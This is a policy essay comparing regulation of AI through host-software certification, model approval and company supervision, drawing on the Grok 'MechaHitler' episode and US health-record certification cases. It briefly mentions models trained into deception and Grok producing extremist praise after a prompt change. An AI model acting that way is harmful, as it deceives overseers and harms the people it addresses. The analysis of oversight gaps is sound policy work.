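# Regulating AI by certifying the software it runs in

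## Regulating the host software or the model

An AI model is a trained system that turns inputs into outputs. Its developer stores it as a very large set of numbers called weights. Most people use models only through a host, such as a phone app, a hospital's record system, a cloud service or a car. A government that wants to influence what models do can regulate the model itself, or it can regulate the host and leave the host's maker to control the model.

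Regulators were approving cars and aircraft, and certifying health record software, before anyone put a language model into them. Regulating the host can therefore use existing offices, test procedures and inspectors. But host certification, a formal finding that a host meets set requirements, may cover the model inside only loosely, or not at all.

### One request, four layers

Suppose a patient writes to her doctor through a hospital's web portal to say she has felt dizzy since starting a new blood pressure drug. Her message arrives in an inbox in the hospital's electronic health record, where a tool drafts a reply for the doctor to edit and send.

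The model's weights are the lowest level. The developer set them months ago during training, along with many of the model's habits, such as a tendency to reassure people too readily. A legal duty at this level falls on the developer. For example, Article 55(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act, the subject of LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

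A model's weights do nothing until a computer runs them. The service that runs them may belong to the developer, a cloud company, or, if the developer has published the weights, an organization using the model, such as a hospital. The service's operator can add standing instructions to every request (the "system prompt"), filter inputs and outputs, and switch to a newer version of the model. The law can regulate this operator as a supplier, for instance through the security approvals that government buyers require.

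The host application, in this case the health record, comes next, and certification applies at this level. Its maker decides which parts of the patient's chart to send with her message, how to word the drafting instructions, whether a draft can go out without a doctor's click, and whether the screen marks it as machine-written.

The last party is the hospital, which decides whether to turn the tool on, which doctors can use it, and who checks the drafts. Malpractice law already applies to hospitals, and lawmakers can add more rules. Texas's House Bill 1709 would have required developers, distributors and users alike to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, banking, health care and the like. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) treats the bill as the leading American example of regulation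 by use.

### What a certificate is

In certification, an assessor checks whether a product meets set criteria by testing it, auditing its maker or, in the least rigorous form, reading documents the maker submits. If the product meets them, a certifier issues the certificate. The maker can also act as certifier and declare that its own product conforms, as Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues note in *AI Certification* (2021). They rate this self-certification as easy to run but poor at keeping certificates accurate, because the maker has an interest in the result.

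Products change after they are assessed, so a serious program also needs surveillance (repeat tests, site visits, a channel for complaints) and the power to withdraw a certificate. The management research that Cihon and colleagues review supports continuous assessment by qualified outsiders who gather their own evidence. It also suggests that failure should significantly hurt the maker's reputation or sales.

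A certificate can fail because the product does not meet the criteria, which Cihon and colleagues call symbol-substance decoupling. It can also fail because meeting the criteria does not achieve the program's purpose, which they call means-ends decoupling. For example, a health record system could pass every test of its login and data export but contain a model that drafts bad replies to patients. Its certificate would be accurate but would not protect patients from those replies.

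Malta's experience suggests that companies often won't seek a certificate that no law requires. The Maltese government opened a voluntary program for AI systems in summer 2020. In most cases, an applicant had to fit its system with a "harness" to contain specified failures and a logging component stored physically in Malta. When Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2021, nobody had applied. US certification of health records is also voluntary, but Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, pays hospitals less if they don't use certified records. This gives hospitals a financial reason to use certified records, and it gave the US health department influence over the makers of those records in 2024, when it required them to supply information about predictive tools.

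App store review resembles certification in that someone examines an app before the public can have it, but the examiner is a private company that applies its own rules and can change them. Because the company controls access to the store, it can refuse an app or act against one already on sale, as Apple did over the chatbot Grok in 2026. Contract terms are an even weaker check because they require no examination. A cloud provider's acceptable use policy, for example, lists what customers may not do with the service. The provider may learn of a breach only afterwards, if at all, and can then cut the customer off.

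### The case for regulating the host

The maker of health record software knows what its drafting tool is for, while the developer of a general-purpose model either doesn't know or knows it only as one of many uses that customers might try. This matters because the same sentence can be harmless in a novel and dangerous in a reply to a patient.

The host's maker also controls much of what turns a bad output into a harm. It can withhold parts of the chart, reword the instructions, deny the model permission to send anything, or put the patient's drug list next to the draft so that the doctor notices a mistake. A mediocre model that can only propose text to a doctor may well do less damage than an excellent one that can change prescriptions by itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the general point bluntly: "There is no such thing as a safe model per se." They see safety as mostly a property of the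 systems and processes around a model. (They do not go on to favor host certification; their own answer is to regulate the company.)

Rules on use also cover more parties, since they apply to everyone who uses the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the Texas bill, as worded, might have required an impact assessment from an employer who merely posted a job on social media, because the network's algorithm decides who sees the post. A rule for hiring software would put the same work on a few dozen vendors, who at least know how their products work.

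In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, showed how much a chatbot's behavior depends on the software around the model's weights. On July 8 it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI apologized and said the root cause was "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok ..." that was "independent of the underlying language model," according to the statement reproduced in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on a bad update* reports that the update went in at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and stayed live for 16 hours. It reactivated a set of discarded instructions. One of them, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*,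 made Grok mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering, including extremist posts. xAI then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

If that account is right, nobody changed the weights, and a regulator who had tested and approved the model on July 6 would have approved the same weights that produced praise of Hitler two days later. Brundage points out in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* that the choice of system prompt on a given day is part of the system, so it can't be determined by inspecting the model.

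xAI had an obvious motive to blame a stray piece of code over its main product, and the record is a little messier than its apology. Its first statement, in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), promised to block hate speech before Grok posted, which is a host-level fix, but it also talked about updating the model. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the July 4 weekend xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect," and judged that training had likely played a role as well. That seems right. An instruction to match the tone of a thread produces praise of Hitler only if the model's training has left such text within easy reach.

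Still, a host certifier could have looked for this failure. xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" for an episode of Holocaust denial in May, and had promised checks so that nobody could alter Grok's prompts without review. After July, members of Congress asked xAI what those checks were (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). An auditor could routinely test whether a change to the instructions needs a second person's approval. The episode doesn't show whether a separate host company would have caught the problem, because xAI owned both the model and the social network.

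### The case for regulating the model

Some dangers in a model are hard for the host's maker to detect. A maker of hospital software, for example, has little chance of finding out whether training has left a model with a tendency to deceive, or with knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Cihon and colleagues use the term "Potemkin attributes" for qualities that no outsider can observe, such as how thoroughly a developer tested its system. Certification is supposed to reveal these qualities, but a host certifier questions the host's maker, who is usually an outsider to the model too.

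Approving the model directly would address the source of the risk. The most detailed plan for this, *Certified Safe* (2024), borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs. It covers any model whose training will exceed a large computation threshold.

Before training, the developer applies for a Training Authorization. The application describes the model, gives a timeline, estimates how the model's capabilities will grow, and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place. During training, which is monitored, the regulator and developer draw up a "certification basis," a list of requirements for legal release, and plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator verifies the results. A model that passes gets a deployment card stating the conditions of lawful use,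 plus continuing safety duties. The regulator can also order a recall, much as the FAA grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft in early 2024 until they passed inspection.

One advantage of the plan is that the regulator would see few applications, because only a handful of developers can afford the largest models. Checks before training also protect against theft, which matters because a thief who copies the weights gets, in effect, the whole model without paying to train it.

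This approach is weak because nobody has a good list of requirements or reliable experiments to prove them, as *Certified Safe* acknowledges. The threshold is also a problem. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set it at 10^26 operations of training computation. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini and a preview of the larger o1, models that work through a problem at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, though it beat many of the leading models of the time at mathematics and coding. They add that a law triggered by dangerous properties instead of computation would reward developers for not looking for those properties.

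Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, objects on principle to regulating a model for what it could do. The comparison with humans is limited because a model, unlike a person, can be copied a million times overnight. Regulators also hold back drugs and aircraft before they have hurt anyone.

Federal lawmakers have still become more open to the idea. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out principles that include federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). An earlier bipartisan House draft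 would suspend state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Regulating the model does not remove the need to check the host software, however. *Certified Safe* foresees that a firm might cheat by getting one model approved and deploying another, which can only be caught by checking what is running inside the product. Direct duties can fail in other ways too. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared code, and LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the European reporting duty is legally uncertain.

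### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer rather than the model or its uses. In their sample text, a developer comes under supervision once it spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. The supervisor looks at the whole firm, including how it guards its technical secrets, how it vets staff, and what it does with models it never releases. They compare this with banking, where a lapse in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A pill, by contrast, does not become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after shipping it.

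The best argument for Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach of regulating companies is that an AI model reached over a network is more like the bank account than the pill. Their approach also covers systems that combine dozens of small models, none of which would cross a computation threshold alone. But a supervisor of five or ten giant developers will not read the drafting instructions in a hospital's inbox software, and most makers of health-record software would fall far below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, outside their proposal and accept that some rules on use may be warranted. Company regulation and host regulation could coexist without much overlap.

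### When gatekeeping works

Certifying hosts in order to control models means having one private party police another. Legal scholars call the policing party a gatekeeper. The standard account is Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, which deals with liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, such as the accountant who won't sign a fraudulent client's books. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty. In plainer words:

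1. The misconduct is serious, and penalties that the state can realistically impose on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. Private parties have too little reason of their own to act as gatekeepers.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other routes to market it has.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

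Kraakman had fraud in mind. The nearest equivalent of that misconduct in AI is supplying a model unfit for the use, and with that adjustment the conditions apply fairly well.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. A handful of large American developers are easy to find and rich enough to pay fines, so a regulator could go after them directly. Gatekeeping makes more sense against an anonymous group that publishes model weights from abroad. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper duties in general are worth having only if adding them deters wrongdoing more cheaply than direct liability would, which is very difficult to show.

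On the second condition, hosts have mixed motives. Laidlaw (2010) observes in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they can prevent. The maker of health record software does benefit, at least in the short run, because it charges for the drafting tool, but it also has customers who fear lawsuits. Which motive is stronger will vary with the product.

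The third condition concerns whether people can bypass the certified software. A doctor who finds the certified tool too restrictive can open a consumer chatbot in another window and paste in the patient's message. Zittrain describes the same problem in file sharing, where newer programs often worked without a central website that a court could shut down.

The fourth condition, the cost of detection, depends on the kind of monitoring required. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn away bad customers on simple grounds, from chaperones, who monitor a client closely over a long relationship. Under a one-time certificate the host acts as a bouncer, but a model that changes every few months needs a chaperone's long-term monitoring, which is expensive.

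Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties. Withdrawing the certificate for health record software would hurt the hospitals that bought the software, which may make a regulator slow to act. A badly drafted duty can also penalize companies for being careful. In a 1995 defamation case, a New York court held the online service Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because it screened its users' posts. An earlier court had cleared its rival CompuServe as a passive conduit. The Prodigy court acknowledged that the company might now prefer to screen less. A host that examines its model closely could likewise be held to a stricter standard if the law treats knowledge as fault.

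### Three gaps

Any approval of the host software assumes that the model inside it stays much as it was when someone last checked it. In January, an assessor might test the inbox tool on 200 sample messages and find that its drafts tell dizzy patients to call the clinic.

In March the record's maker changes the model that the button runs to a cheaper one, which is called *model replacement*. The product name, screens and certificate stay the same, but the 200 test results came from a model that the hospital no longer uses.

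In June the hospital asks for drafts that sound more like its own doctors, so the maker trains the model further on several thousand old replies. This *fine-tuning* changes the model's weights, and experiments have shown that it can change behavior well beyond tone. Most of the old replies went to patients whom a doctor had already examined. The new drafts are shorter and more soothing, and some omit the advice to call the clinic.

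In September the maker stops running the model itself and starts sending each message over the network to an AI company's servers, which is called a *remote call*. The AI company can now alter the weights, filters or standing instructions overnight. If it did, the maker could still declare in good faith that it had changed nothing since September, and the doctor would see the same inbox as before. Only the AI company would know about the change, and the certifier has no dealings with that company.

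## What certification of US health records caught and missed

The health record software containing that inbox tool would probably be federally certified. The United States has certified such software since 2010. Prosecutors have since brought fraud cases over certification, and researchers have measured how certified products perform in hospitals. Most of the evidence is about ordinary software, but one case concerns a predictive model that hundreds of hospitals ran within their health record software.

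### How the program works

When Congress passed the HITECH Act in February 2009 to promote electronic records, most American doctors did not use them. Henricks (2011), in *"Meaningful use" of electronic health records and its relevance to laboratories*, cites surveys from around that time in which a quarter of office-based physicians had at least a basic system and a tenth had a fully functional one.

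The Act split the job between two parts of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) wrote the criteria for what the software had to be able to do. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which run the two big public insurance programs, decided how doctors and hospitals had to use the software to earn federal money, a standard they called "meaningful use." Both issued their first rules in July 2010.

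ONC leaves testing and certification to outside bodies that it authorizes or that are accredited. The Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2017) describes the process. A developer first attests to a certification body that its product meets the criteria, then takes the product to a testing laboratory. There the product must work through a standard script, which the developer can read beforehand. If the product passes, the certification body issues the certificate, and the product appears on a public list. The developer must then ensure that the product continues to meet the criteria in doctors' offices, and must cooperate with later checks.

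The criteria in the 2011 and 2014 editions included ordering drugs and scans electronically, warning of drug interactions and allergies, and logging what users did. The 2014 edition also required software to export patients' data in a standard format.

Federal payments made this voluntary certificate close to compulsory. A doctor had to use a certified record to collect up to $44,000 from Medicare over five years, or up to $63,750 from Medicaid over six. Hospital payments started from a base of $2 million. From 2015, Medicare cut its fees to most doctors who had not shown meaningful use, by 1% at first and by 3% from 2017.

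Government payments succeeded in spreading electronic health records. According to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026), the government distributed more than $30 billion, and more than 95% of hospitals and almost 90% of clinics have installed electronic records.

### eClinicalWorks and the sixteen drug codes

The 2014 edition required electronic prescriptions to use RxNorm, a standard vocabulary with a separate code for each drug, formulation and dose. Shared codes let a pharmacy's computer interpret an order the same way as the doctor's computer.

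eClinicalWorks, a Massachusetts company whose website claimed more than 850,000 users, had not built this in. The Department of Justice alleges that the company read the public test script, found the 16 drugs that the testers would ask for, and typed those 16 codes directly into the software it was submitting. It won its certificate in July 2013.

The retest reflects worse on the program. In May 2015 the certification body checked eClinicalWorks's product again with the same script and the same 16 drugs, and it passed, although the software was still sending no RxNorm codes to pharmacies. In December 2016, after learning of the government's investigation, the company told HHS that it had not included the codes before August of that year. The gap had lasted three years. In the meantime the software sent other codes, some of which did not match the drug description beside them. In March 2016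 the company warned customers that a mismatch could lead a pharmacy to dispense the wrong drug or strength.

The certification body did catch one failure in spring 2015, when it found that the software broke the rule on exporting all patients' records at once. An employee had written internally that he did not think the company wanted "to make it easy to extract tons of patient data." Customers had been complaining about the export problem, which may be why it was discovered. Doctors notice when they can't export 5,000 records, but nothing on their screens shows them that a drug code is missing.

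The wider case began in May 2015, when whistleblower Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, sued on the government's behalf. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* gives the terms of the 2017 settlement, which also resolved allegations that eClinicalWorks had paid customers to promote its product. Delaney received about $30 million, and the company accepted five years of oversight by an independent software-quality organization. No court found the company liable for the alleged conduct.

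The fault here was in the host's own functions. ONC's certification criteria covered the missing function, in section 170.314(b)(3) of the federal rules, but the testing failed to establish whether the software had it. Testers could easily fix that weakness by drawing the test drugs at random from the full vocabulary on the day of the test. The temptation to cheat may not be limited to one firm, though. The Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* against NextGen Healthcare, another large record maker, also alleges false statements in connection with the incentive payments.

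### Practice Fusion and the opioid alert

Practice Fusion gave doctors its record software for free and earned part of its revenue from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts. In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), the company admits to taking money from an opioid maker for an alert meant to raise sales of extended-release opioids, which are highly addictive and suitable for few patients. The document does not name the opioid maker, but Reuters identified it as Purdue Pharma, according to RACmonitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company*.

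The two companies first discussed a tool to screen patients for their risk of abusing opioids, but dropped the idea. Practice Fusion's staff instead estimated that a pain alert would bring the manufacturer 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in additional revenue. The contract, effective in March 2016, was worth $959,700, most of it for the alert. Under the contract, the project was to follow national guidelines.

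The alert had three parts. One encouraged the doctor to record a pain score. Another suggested a longer pain questionnaire for patients with a chronic pain diagnosis or two recent scores of four or more out of ten. The last called for a follow-up plan and offered a menu of treatments that presented opioids, including extended-release ones, as equal options alongside physical therapy and acetaminophen. The manufacturer's marketing staff had asked for extended-release opioids to be included. That same March, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and, when they did use opioids, to start with immediate-release ones. People at both companies read the guidance while designing the alert but left out its recommendations.

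The alert ran from July 2016 to spring 2019 and fired about 230 million times. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. This comparison doesn't show how much the alert contributed, because doctors with more pain patients would see it more often anyway. But Practice Fusion told its client at a December 2016 meeting that prescriptions were shifting toward the extended-release drugs. At the same meeting, it presented data in which those drugs were the least effective of the treatments compared, with pain falling in only 39% of the patients who took them.

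The alert worked as software, but its content was at fault. The 2014 edition required certified records to support such alerts and to let a doctor look up who had developed and funded them, but it did not require anyone to judge whether the advice was sound. Prosecutors relied on the law against kickbacks. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes a criminal settlement under which an independent organization must approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion can use it. Certification had never included a review of medical content, and the settlement imposed one only on this company.

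The civil part of the settlement covered 13 other sponsored alerts. It also covered allegations that Practice Fusion, like eClinicalWorks, had deceived its certification body. The government said that several versions of the software could not export a standard set of patient summaries, although the company had claimed they could, and that the company disabled the export feature after certification.

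### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic, whose record software many large hospital systems use, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalized logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula that adds up weighted items from the patient's chart.

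*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 adults who stayed at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of their 38,455 stays, or 7%.

The model's area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen stay with sepsis above a randomly chosen stay without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. An alert is most useful when doctors have not already acted, but the model identified only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

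Epic disputed the findings, objecting that the researchers had picked a low alert threshold (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). This objection is weak because a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more patients, and the area under the curve doesn't depend on the threshold.

A better argument concerned how to define sepsis, which Epic had done with billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior author conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but called billing codes alone an imprecise definition that means little to patients.

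Michigan was also only one hospital system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to a respectable 0.83 across several external validations. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes how researchers at MetroHealth in Cleveland found that patients got antibiotics sooner when staff used Epic's warning system. A mediocre model can evidently still help if a hospital has a good routine for using it.

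Epic replaced its sepsis model in 2022. The company told reporters that it had begun work on the new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). Version 2 combines many small decision trees and uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Hospitals can also train it on their own past patients.

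The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. False alarms remained a problem. With the alert set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to work through 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours.

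The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a central tester could not have certified one threshold for both. All four health systems had also fine-tuned the model on their own data, so the study doesn't show how the untuned product would perform.

The problem with version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was its accuracy, which no certification criterion addressed. Epic's health record software could pass the certification tests with a good sepsis model, a bad one or none. Even the 2024 rule on predictive tools, which required developers to supply a list of "source attributes," set no minimum accuracy. Certification also did not move hospitals off the old model. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organizations with 731 hospitals using version 2, and more than 100 organizations still using version 1.

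### Checking products after installation

All three failures persisted in software that doctors were using every day, so testing in the field is an obvious answer. Congress required it in the 21st Century Cures Act. Each year a developer of certified software writes a plan for testing its product in real clinics, choosing the methods and measures itself, then runs the tests and publishes the results.

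Handley, Farlese and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningfully meeting the interoperability mandate*, read the reports for 2022 and 2023 from eight developers with the largest market shares. They looked at one criterion, the ability to send, receive and display a summary when a patient moves between providers. Three researchers separately judged whether each report made clear how often the exchange succeeded, and concluded that none of the eight developers had reported meaningfully in either year.

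Most developers reported raw counts. Five years after its settlement, eClinicalWorks reported how many messages its customers had sent and received, but not how many had failed. Oracle Cerner reported how often users opened a document in an average month. But Athenahealth counted both successes and failures, so a reader could work out a failure rate, and MEDITECH gave success rates. Even so, a hospital could not have compared the eight products.

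The certification bodies had accepted these reports because their job was only to check that the reports were complete. Handley and colleagues add that the bodies' own inspections were underfunded and may be biased, because the developers are the bodies' customers.

Co and colleagues compared how a product performs as its maker ships it with how it performs in hospitals. They studied Medi-Span, a database of drug rules that hospitals add to their record software to warn about dangerous orders. They used a test from the Leapfrog Group, a hospital-safety organization, in which staff enter invented patients into the hospital's live system, order unsafe drugs for them, and record which orders trigger a warning. Leapfrog prevents gaming by giving each hospital a slightly different set of orders, which would have stopped eClinicalWorks from gaming its certification test.

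With every alert switched on, Medi-Span scored 94%. The 358 hospitals that used it averaged 61% in 2017, 66% in 2018 and 69% in 2019, and in 2018 individual hospitals scored anywhere from 24% to 100%. The gaps were widest for the more complicated checks:

| Type of check | Medi-Span as shipped | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36% |
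| Interaction between two drugs | 100% | 78% |
| Potentially fatal orders | 100% | 81% |
| Drug allergy | 100% | 97% |
| Drug given by the wrong route | 50% | 95% |

The brand of record software accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores after the researchers adjusted for hospital size, ownership and similar factors. They attributed the variation to how each hospital had configured the product. That is plausible, since 16 hospitals in one health system with the same record software and drug database scored between 26% and 89% in separate data from 2024. But the study did not measure the configurations directly, and its statistical model left more than 96% of the variation unexplained. Two of the five authors work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span and has an interest in attributing the problem to hospitals.

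The right target isn't quite 94% either. Hospitals turn alerts off because doctors who see too many stop reading them. But a hospital that lets through a fifth of potentially fatal orders has probably turned off the wrong ones. Certification of the record software doesn't show this, because the certifiers never tested hospitals' settings. Testing every installation separately was impractical.

### What certification achieved

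The program did much of what Congress set it up to do. Federal payments drove most of the adoption of electronic records, and some hospitals would have bought them anyway, but certification set the requirements for the software that the payments subsidized. Doctors who took the payments got software that was supposed to check for drug interactions, keep a log, and record diagnoses and prescriptions in vocabularies that other systems could read. Without those requirements, the subsidy could have gone to products that locked patients' data in.

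Data exchange improved less than adoption did, and Handley and colleagues still call it a longstanding challenge. But certified products must now be able to send, receive and display a standard summary of a patient's care, and seven of the eight developers in their study reported figures for summaries received.

The Leapfrog scores are also weak evidence that certification criteria can shape practice. Nearly every hospital in the study had working drug-allergy checks, which the certification rules named, but few caught errors related to the patient's age, which the rules did not single out. The criteria may explain only part of this difference, since allergy checks are also simpler to run. Hospitals did less well on drug-interaction checks, which the rules also named.

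Certification also gave prosecutors power over developers. Because federal payments depended on the certificate, a developer who lied to get it caused its customers to submit false claims to the government, which can recover triple damages for them. The two settlements totaled $300 million, though part of that was for kickbacks. A developer considering a shortcut today has more to fear from a former employee or an unhappy customer than from the test.

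### Lessons for AI

Raj Ratwani, David Classen and Christopher Longhurst drew on this history in a 2024 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, *The compelling need for shared responsibility of AI oversight*. Ratwani also worked on the study of developers' reports, and Classen on the Medi-Span study. According to This Week Health's summary, *Shared Responsibility of AI Oversight* (2024), the three proposed national laboratories that would test and certify AI tools before regulators approve them. The laboratories would check whether the tools had diverse training data and improved patient outcomes in real settings, and developers would share responsibility for the testing with others.

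Testing AI tools only in a laboratory could repeat the mistake made in certifying health records, since the Medi-Span drug database would have passed a laboratory test with 94%. Co and colleagues cite the *JAMA* article in support of local testing and continuous monitoring, and they expect the gap between laboratory and hospital performance to be wider for AI than for fixed drug rules. Hospitals will customize AI tools as they customized the drug database. Their patient data also differ, and small changes in the data can make a model's performance drift. Co and colleagues recommend that hospitals test AI tools for ordering medication at least once a year, using a test like Leapfrog's.

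Finding someone to do the work would be difficult. Handley and colleagues suggest an independent organization to inspect products in use, but concede that budgets for this have always been a problem. The sepsis studies needed university researchers with access to tens of thousands of records, which a small rural hospital doesn't have. A yearly test also suits the inbox tool described earlier less well than a drug database, because the tool's model changed three times between March and September.

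## The 2024 rule on AI in certified health records

In January 2024, ONC required the makers of certified records to disclose how the predictive tools they supply work and how well anyone has tested them. It did not require testing in every hospital, which would be expensive. The requirement is part of a long rule on health software, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), known as HTI-1. The requirement, at 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), covers "decision support interventions," meaning the alerts, risk scores, suggested orders and similar prompts that a record shows to people making decisions.

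Certification had covered decision support since 2010. The first criterion named checks for drug interactions and allergies, and called for other broad categories of decision support without specifying their uses. In 2012 ONC began requiring the software to show the source of its advice. HTI-1 applied the same idea to models, whose advice comes from training data rather than a medical guideline.

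ONC published the first version in April 2023 as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2023), which covered many more tools than the final version. Makers of health record software had until December 31, 2024 to give their customers updated software. Commenters asked for more time, but ONC kept this deadline while extending others, according to FedScoop's *HHS maintains deadline for AI transparency requirements in new tech certification rule*. From January 1, 2025, software had to meet the new criterion to satisfy the federal definition of a basic electronic health record, which gave companies selling to hospitals a strong reason to comply.

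### Which tools counted

To count as predictive decision support, a tool had to support decisions using an algorithm or model that learned relationships from training data. Its output could be a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. In its May 2024 guide to the criterion, ONC (2024) gives examples of tools that meet the definition and tools that don't.

A model that estimates the risk of sepsis counts under the rule because it learned from patient records. The SOFA index, which rates how badly a patient's organs are failing, does not count, because a panel of experts wrote its rules. Software that routes patients' messages counts if it learned from who answered similar messages in the past, but not if it follows a fixed rule for each type of message. Body mass index does not count, because it is plain arithmetic. A child's growth chart uses numbers from a national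 sample of children, but it is also excluded because it only describes how a single measurement is distributed. Software that makes a scanned page searchable is excluded because it doesn't support a decision.

The rule covers large language models. They learn by predicting the next word of a text, and because the text itself contains the right answer, developers can measure how accurate the predictions are. ONC excluded unsupervised models, which learn from data without right answers, because nobody could fill in many of the required fields for them. It lists models that draft clinical notes as likely to be covered. The inbox tool that drafts replies to patients probably would be too, since it proposes what the doctor should say.

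The definition did not depend on a tool's risk or on whether its purpose was medical. A model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment could meet it. ONC cited research on racial bias in appointment scheduling as evidence that such models can harm patients.

In later clarifications, ONC says that the record maker, not ONC, must decide whether a tool meets the definition. A company could therefore avoid a lot of paperwork by deciding that a borderline tool doesn't meet it.

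### The 31 source attributes

The record maker had to complete 31 fields, called source attributes, for each predictive tool it supplied. ONC built the list from 17 existing sets of recommendations for reporting on medical models. It favored items that appeared in many of them, that users could understand, that would help reveal bias, or that would show whether a model works outside the setting where it was built.

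| Group | What the fields cover | Fields the record maker could mark as unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | Developer's name and contact details; who funded the tool; what value it produces; whether that is a prediction, a recommendation or something else | 0 of 4 |
| Purpose | Intended use; intended patients; intended users; whether the tool informs, augments or replaces a clinician's decision | 0 of 4 |
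| Cautions | Tasks, situations or patients to avoid; known risks and limitations | 0 of 2 |
| Development | Which patients' data the developer included or excluded; whether the tool uses race, sex, age, language, social circumstances and similar variables; how representative the data are; how relevant they are to the place of use | 0 of 4 |
| Fairness in development | How the developer tried to make the output fair; how it dealt with bias | 0 of 2 |
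| External validation | Where someone tested the tool on outside data; who did so; how representative those data were; how the test worked | 4 of 4 |
| Measured performance | Validity and fairness on data from the original source; validity and fairness on outside data; studies of the effect on patients | 3 of 5 |
| Monitoring | How and how often the record maker checks validity and fairness over time; validity and fairness on the hospital's own data | 2 of 4 |
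| Updates | How and how often the tool is updated; how often its performance is corrected | 2 of 2 |

The rule did not prescribe how to measure validity or fairness, and it set no minimum for either. A maker of records software could have chosen a measure that made its model look better, or reported results as poor as those of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan, and still complied.

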